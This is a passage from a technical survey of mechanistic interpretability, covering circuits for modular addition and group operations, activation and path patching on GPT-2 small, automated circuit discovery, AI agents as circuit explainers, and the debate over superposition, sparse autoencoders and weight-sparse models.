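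They also ran tests that could decide between the two accounts. If the neurons only need to distinguish zero from non-zero, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should help, because ReLU discards negative inputs. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect. Flipping the sign of one shuffle's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, while flipping both signs changed nothing.

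Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both groups had missed. The main representation for five cards uses four-dimensional matrices that permute a set of five evenly spaced vectors, one for each card. Each neuron's weights come from one of the 25 possible pairs of these vectors. Projecting the five vectors onto a line gives at most five values, which explains why the contributions take so few. This confirms both Chughtai and colleagues' claim that representations organise the weights and Stander and colleagues' account of what the neurons respond to.

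Wu and colleagues also set a harder test by turning each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the weights. With their own explanation, the program ran three times faster than checking all 14,400 pairs, but it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee.

The original ablations were sound, but they only showed which directions in the network mattered, and both algorithms use those directions. Stander and colleagues concluded that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly, even in a network this small.

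### How many poor neurons give one good answer

The work on shuffles explained individual neurons, and later researchers did the same for modular addition. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed the pizza algorithm's angle doubling only by running the MLP layer on every input. The paper describes the layer as computing a numerical integral, with many neurons each contributing a small piece of the sum.

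He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked out how the pieces fit together. They trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons and no attention on all 529 pairs for p = 23. Each neuron has one input weight for every number, which it uses for both x and y, and one output weight for every possible answer j. After training, both sets of weights formed waves at a single frequency:

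input weight for j = α cos(wj + φ)
output weight for j = β cos(wj + 2φ)

The phase φ shifts the wave along the numbers. In every neuron, the output phase was double the input phase. All 11 possible frequencies appeared. Within each frequency, the phases covered the circle almost evenly, and the sizes α and β were similar in all neurons.

To see why doubling matters, replace ReLU with squaring, which makes the algebra exact. The neuron adds its two input weights, squares the sum and multiplies by the output weight. Apart from a constant, its contribution to the logit for j is

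cos²(w(x−y)/2) × [cos(w(x+y−j)) + 2 cos(wj+2φ) + cos(w(x+y+j)+4φ)]

The first term in the brackets is the score that the clock and the pizza also use. Because the output phase is doubled, φ drops out of this term but not the other two. Those two terms are noise that makes any single neuron unreliable, but because they depend on φ, they cancel when the outputs of a whole group of neurons with evenly spaced phases are added, and the sum gives the right answer.

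Squaring simplifies ReLU, but He and colleagues had evidence that it keeps the important part. ReLU(x) equals half of x plus half of |x|, and the contributions from x also cancel across neurons, leaving the symmetric part, |x|. When they replaced ReLU in the trained network with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, accuracy stayed at 100%. With x or x³, which have no symmetric part, accuracy fell to about 4%, no better than guessing.

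The factor in front of the brackets is the square of the one that weakens the pizza algorithm. He and colleagues proved that even with every frequency and perfectly even phases, this factor creates smaller false peaks at 2x and 2y. For 5 + 4 with p = 7, the correct answer 2 scores 1.25, while 3 (from 5 + 5) and 1 (from 4 + 4) score 0.375 and the rest score −0.5. Larger weights widen the gap until softmax gives the correct answer nearly all the probability.

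This network uses every frequency, whereas the one Nanda and colleagues studied used five out of 56. McCracken and colleagues traced the difference to the architecture. They found that adding a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer greatly reduces the number of frequencies.

### Frequencies competing from the start

A neuron's random starting weights mix all the frequencies, and training selects one. He and colleagues traced the selection to two initial properties of each frequency: its size in the input and output weights, and its misalignment, which is the difference between the output phase and twice the input phase. Training gradually removes the misalignment, and a frequency grows faster the better aligned it is. Growth also accelerates with size, so small early leads widen, and the frequency that starts large and nearly aligned ends up dominating the neuron.

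When the starting weights are small, the frequencies in a neuron barely affect each other at first. This let He and colleagues prove which frequency would eventually dominate a neuron, given its starting weights. Few accounts of trained networks allow such a prediction. The main proof covers neurons that square their input, early in training.

However, their analysis assumes that waves matter, because it splits the weights into waves from the outset. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derived the waves from the training data instead. For a fixed first number x, the answer is always the second number shifted by x places. Waves are the patterns that every such shift leaves unchanged except for their phase. As a result, the main terms of the early training updates act on each frequency separately. In the derivation, weight decay also acts as a threshold. In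 their experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew each had one dominant frequency.

The activation function limits what a network can compute with waves. Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, studied networks that take each number as a point on the circle in the complex plane and raise sums of these points to a fixed power. Squaring a sum produces the product of the two points, which is the point for a + b, but it can't produce the point for a − b. Algebra of this kind correctly predicted the outcome of 99.8% of 585 training runs. ReLU networks have no such limit and could at least memorise every task.

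### The learning rule changes the size of the circuit

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add modulo 31, using different learning rules (ways of turning errors into weight changes). Every rule that led to success on unseen pairs produced the same wave-based computation, but the number of neurons carrying it out varied widely.

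With Adam, a standard optimiser, the first layer had the equivalent of about 154 equally active neurons, judging by the size of their outgoing weights. Adam's training signal is much stronger for some neurons than for others, and weight decay shrinks the neurons whose signal is too weak. Sager and colleagues rescaled the signal to the same strength for every neuron in the layer, without changing its direction. The effective number of neurons rose to 254, while accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. Applying the new rule to an already trained network also spread its circuit across more neurons.

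Outgoing weights somewhat exaggerate the change. When Sager and colleagues instead removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on the correct logit, their index of how evenly neurons contributed (where 1 means perfectly evenly) rose from 0.42 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.99 for the weights. Spread-out circuits tolerated the loss of random neurons better, while concentrated ones tolerated heavier pruning and learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using neurons that had been idle. The size of a circuit in a trained network therefore depends partly on the training method, so it doesn't show how large a circuit the task requires.

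### Conditions that large models do not meet

These studies show that ordinary training can produce an algorithm that people can write down, trace to particular weights and test. They provide much less evidence about how often this happens in large models. Stander and colleagues noted that they had a small network, every possible input and a ready-made mathematical language for describing what each neuron computes, yet they still found the work difficult. A language model, by contrast, adds numbers with weights that also serve thousands of other tasks.

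Nanda and colleagues noted that their analysis took a lot of manual effort and covered a task that a single circuit solves, while larger models use many more circuits on harder problems. Chughtai and colleagues added that reverse-engineering one network isn't enough to understand others trained on the same task, because even their networks with the same design learned different representations.

Researchers don't yet have complete accounts of all tiny networks either. Among the one-layer Transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy, only 34% had embeddings that formed clean circles. Their threshold was strict, so some of the other networks may have come close. But some had numbers arranged along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and they left a detailed analysis of those networks for later work.

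## Intervening on a trained language model to find a circuit

Researchers can't yet explain a whole language model as completely as a tiny network, so they usually choose one narrow behaviour, change something inside the model while it runs, and check whether the behaviour changes. The parts that affect the behaviour make up its circuit.

### Swapping activations between two prompts

A model that reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" needs to predict "Mary" as the next word. If the second "John" is replaced with "Mary", the answer becomes "John". Because the two prompts differ in only one word, the differences between the model's activations on them mostly reflect who gives the drink to whom.

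The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" measures the model's preference. Suppose this logit difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the altered one. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on the altered prompt but replaces one activation, such as a head's output at the last position, with its value from the clean prompt. Everything after it is then free to change. If the logit difference rises to 2, the patch has recovered three quarters of the gap:

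recovery = (patched − altered) / (clean − altered) = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75%

Researchers average such scores over many pairs of prompts. Patching an activation from the clean prompt into the altered run is called denoising, and it tests whether a part is sufficient for the answer. Researchers can also put an activation from the altered prompt into the clean run, which is called noising and tests whether the part is necessary. The two methods can give opposite results. If two heads both copy "Mary" and either is enough, denoising one recovers the whole answer, but noising one does no harm. If the answer needs both heads, denoising one achieves nothing, while noising one ruins the answer.

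Ablation removes a part's contribution. The simplest way is to set its output to zero, but later parts may rely on the constant portion of that output. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, which keeps the constant portion and removes only what varies between prompts. Resample ablation replaces the output with the part's output on another prompt.

A head can affect the answer directly, by adding to the logits, or indirectly, by changing what later heads do. Path patching separates these routes. To measure what head A contributes through head B, a researcher does the following:

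1. Run the model on both prompts and save all the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with A's output taken from the other prompt and all other heads frozen at their clean values. Save the input that B would receive.
3. Run the clean prompt once more, changing only B's input to the saved one, and measure the logit difference.

### Twenty-six heads for one missing name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John, a task they called indirect object identification. Across 100,000 prompts built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Their altered prompts used three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice and there was no right answer.

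They started at the logits and worked backwards, looking for attention heads that affect the output, then for heads that affect those heads. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads and grouped them into seven classes. The table shows how information moves forwards through these heads in the example.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | Mark this position as coming after "John" |
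| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is repeated |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went", using the mark there, and add to the same signal |
| Inhibition | 4 | final "to" | Read the signal and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 3 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | final "to" | Attend to names and lower their logits |
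| Backup name-mover | 8 | final "to" | Take over if the name movers are missing |

The name movers gave the right name 59% of their attention on average. To check that they copy names, Wang and colleagues applied each head's OV matrix to the residual stream at a name and converted the result to logits. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculated that this makes the model less confident, which would reduce the loss when it is wrong.

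Replacing the inhibition heads' output made the name movers attend more to the first "John". That output could steer them away from the name itself or from its position. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from prompts that reversed one signal and kept the other. Reversing the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while reversing the position signal lowered it to −0.99, so the model would usually have answered "John". The heads mainly pass along where the repeated name first appeared. Passing along a position is unusual for induction heads, which normally promote the token that came next, and Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the induction heads do it.

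The circuit contains no MLP layers because the researchers left all of them running. Removing the first MLP layer reversed the sign of the logit difference, and removing all the others together lowered the difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore depend on processing that the researchers didn't explain.

### When another head takes over

Removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Path patching after the removal showed that other heads were now supplying the name. Wang and colleagues kept the eight strongest as backups, although only four closely resembled name movers. They suggested that the backups exist because of dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but they didn't test this.

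Backup heads are a problem for any method that scores parts one at a time, because they can make an important part score low. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading the scores can be. With ordinary noising, the name movers scored 0.14 and their backups 0.74, so the backups looked like the main mechanism. They then held some of the later parts at their original values to stop them compensating, and averaged over different choices of which parts to hold. The name movers now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

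### Testing the circuit as a whole

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests of their circuit. One tested faithfulness, meaning whether the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model. When they mean-ablated everything outside the circuit except the MLP layers, the circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it kept 87% of the performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still leave out half the mechanism. If a model had two identical circuits, each sufficient for the task, either one alone would be perfectly faithful. To test for completeness, researchers therefore remove the same heads from the circuit and the model and check whether the two still match. They matched fairly well when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for the sets that made them differ most found one that left a gap of 3.09, or 87% of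 the original logit difference. The sets found this way mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't identify what they had in common.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no unnecessary heads. To test this, the researchers looked, for each head, for a set of other heads whose removal would reveal its contribution. For example, with the other three inhibition heads removed, removing the fourth, head 8.10 (layer 8, head 10), lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head changed the result by at least 1% of the model's logit difference, which is a fairly low threshold.

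A smaller circuit, without the backup heads, the negative heads and some others, came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference. It was therefore more faithful than the full circuit, but it failed the completeness test much more easily, so choosing circuits by faithfulness alone would have favoured the worse explanation.

The circuit did help predict a mistake. The model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, so repeating the correct name, "Mary", should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%. An extra sentence about John didn't have this effect. Wang and colleagues admitted that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

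### The choice of ablation changes the score

Wang and colleagues took their averages from the three-name prompts, because averages from the original prompts would have preserved the information that one name is repeated. A circuit's faithfulness score depends on the method used to remove the rest of the model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the same 26 heads with three methods, on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance. The circuit scored 0.956 with mean ablation, 0.644 with resampling, and 0.906 with constants fitted to keep the output close to the original model's.

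Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. With mean ablation, it gave the model's answer on over 99% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. The circuit explains GPT-2 small's correct answers on this task well but leaves out most of what causes its errors. Average scores barely reflect this gap because the model is so rarely wrong. The researchers then searched for the missing parts and added 63 combinations of a head and a position. On new prompts, these additions raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points.

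### Greater-than and factual recall: tasks for MLP layers

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a task in the same model where MLP layers are central. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. They subtracted the total probability of the invalid two-digit endings from that of the valid ones, and the difference averaged 81.7%. They made the altered prompts by changing the last two digits of the starting year to 01.

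Path patching showed that several attention heads carry information from the "32" to the end of the prompt, where the last four MLP layers use it. The first of these layers affects the output mostly through the other three. The next two raise the logits of years after 32, and the last gives higher logits to roughly the first 50 years after it, as if limiting the length of the war. Each neuron raises or lowers the logits of a fixed pattern of years, so no single neuron makes the comparison, but the ten most important neurons in one layer together roughly compute greater-than.

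When only the circuit received the real starting year and the rest of the model received 01, the score was 72.7%, or 89.5% of the original. Swapping the two inputs gave a score of −36.6%, which means the model preferred invalid years. Hanna and colleagues were less successful in explaining how the MLP layers compare years. Removing the ordering by year that they found in the layers' inputs hardly affected performance, although it had looked like an obvious basis for the comparison.

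Tests on other templates showed that the circuit works beyond the one used to find it, but falls well short of a general ability to compare numbers. The same circuit recovered 88.9% of performance on price ranges ("from $ 1732 to $ 17"), but only 67.8% on rising lists of years, where the model also used another MLP layer and two more heads. When a prompt gave the year a war ended and asked when it started, the model used the same circuit and wrongly predicted later years. For "1732 is smaller than 17", which the circuit could have solved, the model used other parts and repeated 32.

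Labels for the heads' roles don't transfer between tasks either. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 carry the starting year here, but they are labeled induction heads in the circuit for the Mary and John task.

MLP layers also matter for recalling facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues studied this in GPT-2 XL with a form of activation patching called causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". They added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", until the model stopped predicting "Seattle", then restored individual activations from the run without noise. Restoring the output of middle MLP layers at the subject's last token was especially effective at recovering the answer, which suggests that these layers retrieve facts about the subject. The model still needs attention to move the answer to the end of the prompt. This fits Elhelo and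 Geva's finding that Llama-3.1 8B could not name capitals without certain attention heads.

### Automating the search

Path patching by hand takes a lot of experiments. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned the search into an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the model as a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP layers and whose edges are the connections between them:

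1. Start with every edge in place, and begin at the output.
2. For each edge into the current node, replace what it carries with the value from an altered prompt. Measure how much further this moves the output probabilities from the full model's.
3. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, delete the edge permanently.
4. Move back to the next node and repeat until reaching the input.

On greater-than, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, all of which Hanna and colleagues had already found by hand. It was less reliable elsewhere. Its results depended heavily on the choice of measure and altered prompts, and it tended to miss negative name movers because deleting them improves the answer. Conmy and colleagues also warned that the hand-made circuits they compared its results against probably contained mistakes.

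ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (altered activation − clean activation) · gradient

The gradient measures how quickly the logit difference changes as the activation changes. If raising an activation by 1 would add 3 to the logit difference, and the altered prompt lowers the activation by 0.5, the estimated effect on the logit difference is −1.5. Two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every edge.

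The estimate assumes that the effect is linear, which is often wrong. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared the estimates with real patching on a task about completing Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice as large. Even so, ranking edges by these estimates matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommended using the estimates to discard most edges, then running ACDC on the rest.

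According to the review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers later made the resulting circuits more faithful by integrating gradients, or combining the slopes at several points between the two inputs. This method still scores each edge separately, so it can miss parts that matter only together. In 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues introduced JuntaLearner, which patches whole sets of heads at once. It starts with large sets, learns which heads to include more often, and gradually shrinks the sets. On five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it was better than attribution methods at finding heads whose removal harms the chosen task without harming the others.

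*MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove edges from a model's graph. After training on twelve behaviours, the agent could find faithful circuits for new ones without further search.

Circuits found by automatic methods also fail to reproduce many of the model's errors. On the names task with mean ablation, Zhang and colleagues found that circuits from three automatic methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the model's mistakes, even though all three methods were set up to match the full model's output probabilities, including on prompts it got wrong. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, a circuit with 1% of the edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers to hard science questions and 54.4% of its wrong ones, even though 38.4% of the examples used to find the circuit were ones the model got wrong.

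### AI agents as circuit analysts

A list of edges doesn't explain what each part of a circuit does, and researchers have begun to use AI agents for this too. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on 84 small Transformers trained to follow known programs, so the researchers already had the correct explanations. For each part of a circuit, the agent looks at activations, proposes what the part does, then writes and runs code for an intervention that could refute the proposal.

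The best agent for classifying parts, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, put 79% of them in the correct category out of five broad ones. One based on Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly described the overall task for 83% of the circuits. The agents were worse at describing the parts in detail, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually proposed sensible hypotheses but often tested them poorly. Almost half of the code runs failed for a third agent, based on GPT-5.4. On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, Claude explained 8 of 10 parts correctly. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

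Published circuits are a poor test of such agents. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the parts of six circuits that people had already explained. Its explanations often agreed with theirs, but the agent did no better than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results and asked to answer immediately. Claude could also list the heads in the circuit for Mary and John, with their functions, without running any experiments. Khan and colleagues left that task out of their benchmark for this reason.

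Memory didn't explain everything, because performance on that circuit dropped sharply when Haklay and colleagues heavily scrambled the experimental results. Some disagreements also turned out to come from errors in the published account. For example, earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, as a previous-token head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 samples of ordinary text, and the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

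## Neurons, learned features or sparse weights: choosing the parts to explain

Circuits built from attention heads and whole MLP layers leave out what happens inside each layer. Neurons are the obvious smaller part to study, but some are polysemantic, meaning they respond to things that seem unrelated. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both cats and cars, so its firing doesn't show which of the two the network has detected.

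In language models, most neurons seemed to be polysemantic. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic had a person rate how interpretable the neurons of a one-layer Transformer were on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did.

### Storing five features in two dimensions

One possible reason for such neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A two-dimensional space has only two perpendicular directions, so a network that keeps its features perpendicular can store only two. It can store more if the directions overlap, but then the features interfere with each other. This interference does little harm if the features are rarely active together.

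In 2022, researchers at Anthropic and Harvard tested this idea with a very small network. It takes five numbers, each standing for an invented feature, compresses them into two, and tries to recover all five:

h = W x
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ h + b)

Each of the five columns of W is the direction for one feature. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important features in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% zeros, it stored all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

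To see why the pentagon works, suppose each feature is either 0 or 1. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. If each has a length of about 1.2 and every entry of b is −0.45, the network recovers the following values:

| Active features | Recovered values of features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

The network reconstructs a single active feature perfectly, because b and ReLU remove the interference. Two features active at once cause errors. For example, when features 1 and 3 are active, the output omits both and wrongly includes feature 2. But if each feature is independently active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs. A network that stored just two features would lose information whenever any of the other three was active, which is 14% of inputs.

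Larger networks have room for many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The experiment shows that training can produce superposition when features are rare and outnumber the dimensions available. It doesn't show that superposition explains the cat-and-car neuron, because the researchers chose the features themselves, and a real network's features aren't known in advance.

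### Learning a dictionary of features

If a network's activations are sums of a few overlapping directions, a second network might be able to recover those directions. A sparse autoencoder tries to do this. It takes a vector of activations x and rewrites it using a much longer vector f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ f_i

Column i of W_dec is the direction of learned feature i, usually with its length fixed at 1, and f_i is how active that feature is. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

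The Anthropic researchers applied this method to the 512 neurons of their one-layer model and got more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. The median feature was rated 12, compared with 0 for the median neuron. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and again found many interpretable features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders also split some of the polysemantic neurons in that image model into cleaner features. Researchers have since linked learned features into circuits called attribution graphs.

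### Faults in the dictionaries

A dictionary doesn't reproduce the original activations exactly, and the errors make the model worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much worse a language model gets when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations at one layer. Even with the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. A circuit of features needs autoencoders at several layers, which can make the predictions even worse.

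The features in a dictionary also depend on its size. In a larger dictionary, a feature for punctuation may split into separate ones for commas and full stops. Researchers call this feature splitting. Because of it, the number of features in a dictionary is weak evidence of how many the model has.

Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose one feature stands for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", and their directions are perpendicular. On the word "short", both features should have an activation of 1, which adds 2 to the penalty (before multiplying by λ). If the "short" direction tilts to include the "starts with S" direction, the "short" feature alone can give the same reconstruction with an activation of 1.41, which adds only 1.41 to the penalty. Training therefore favours a dictionary in which "starts with S" is inactive on "short". Someone who looked only at the "starts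 with S" feature would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the word's first letter.

Barez and colleagues also list instability across seeds as a known failure. Autoencoders that start from different random weights learn different dictionaries from the same model, so a feature that appears in only one dictionary may reflect the autoencoder more than the model. Features that look interpretable don't prove that a mechanism is real either. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

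Even a perfect dictionary might not make the weights readable. Features in one layer affect later features through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the calculated connections between features can also overlap. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes how this can produce large connections that are useless or even harmful. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, many connections joined pairs of features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

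### Training models with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to keep concepts from becoming tangled during training instead of separating them afterwards. They trained small Transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a network can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

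They tested the models on 20 tasks that each have two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. To find a circuit, they learned an on/off switch for every node. A node is a neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes, a much smaller unit than an attention head. They froze the switched-off nodes at their average values and looked for the smallest set of active nodes that kept the loss at 0.15, which is the loss from always giving the right continuation a probability of 86%. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict code equally well.

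The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the logit of the matching closing mark.

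The neurons and head channels involved have 41 connections in total, including the 9 in this circuit. Other circuits are less isolated. One that decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two uses six channels with 283 connections, and that count leaves out some of the parts involved.

The researchers also used the bracket circuit to predict when the model would fail. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the complete model often failed to close long nested lists properly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

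Sparse models are easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability. For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes a model worse at predicting code. Wider models improve the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce or fully explain a leading model.

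To partly get around this limitation, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. Changing the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and mapping that change to the ordinary model made it much more likely to use the other type of quotation mark. They regard these results as preliminary.

The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but gives evidence that the small circuits' computations differ from those of the full models. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that freezing nodes at their averages is an imperfect test. Their bracket prediction is stronger evidence because it was about the complete model.

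### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Parameter decomposition looks for simple parts in the weights of a model that someone has already trained. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in early 2025, and Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues published a cheaper version, stochastic parameter decomposition, a few months later. The cheaper version writes each weight matrix as a sum of pieces:

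W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads one direction, v_c, and writes to one direction, u_c. Many sums of such pieces give the same matrix, so the method looks for one in which any single input needs only a few pieces. A small helper network estimates each piece's importance for a given input as a number g_c between 0 and 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between g_c and 1 and compares the model's output with the original. A piece with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount, so the output must not depend on it. The loss penalises changes in the output, high importance scores, and any difference between the sum of the pieces and the original weights.

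In the pentagon network, the method should split the matrix W, which has two rows and five columns, into five pieces, one for each column. Any input with one active feature needs only one of these pieces. The 2025 methods recovered this kind of structure from small networks where the researchers already knew the correct pieces.

In 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues extended parameter decomposition to a four-layer language model and found attention behaviour spread over several heads. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the method describes what the network does to its activations as well as which patterns they contain, though only approximately.

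### The case against superposition

In October 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata, one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*. Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence and proposes, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own neurons are readable parts.

The essay re-examines the circuit that introduced superposition. In *Zoom In*, a car feature in InceptionV1 seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons in the next layer. The researchers thought the network was storing the car feature across those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. According to a Chinese news article about the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), AI agents traced the signal and cut connections, and found that the supposed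 dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. This helps the network recognise both cars and dogs, and later layers pass the information to separate circuits for each.

The mistake came partly from the tools researchers used. They had often judged a neuron by generating an image that activated it as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training set has many more dogs than cars, so the generated images tended to look like dogs. Examined with better tools, the cat-and-car neuron appears to detect V shapes, including a fox's pointed face and the spray from a fireboat, while round shapes suppress it.

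*Zoom In* contained only one circuit of this kind, and Cammarata knows of no other published example. If the new interpretation is right, the best-known evidence for superposition in a real vision model no longer holds, though superposition could still occur elsewhere.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, which originally had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. The new version had the same size and training data, but its architecture was changed to help deep layers learn, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally interpretable. Smaller models had neurons for broad categories, such as cars, while larger ones had neurons for particular kinds of car.

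To force the network to combine features, Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. According to 高, all ten neurons were still readable. One covered curves and rings that ten separate detectors had handled before. This is evidence against the idea that networks start packing unrelated features together as soon as they run out of neurons. But the result may not apply to language models, because an early vision layer mostly detects simple shapes, many of them closely related, while a language model also has to store a huge number of unrelated facts.

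The essay's alternative explanation is recursive generalization, in which a neuron's role branches out from one pattern to related ones. In one language model, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

For language models, the main evidence is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treats each neuron as two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% had two related jobs. Between 2% and 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single job. An earlier audit, which Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though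 it used different tools and an older model.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relied less on such judgments. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many separate groups of neurons (the experts). Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text rarely comes close to matching the description. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

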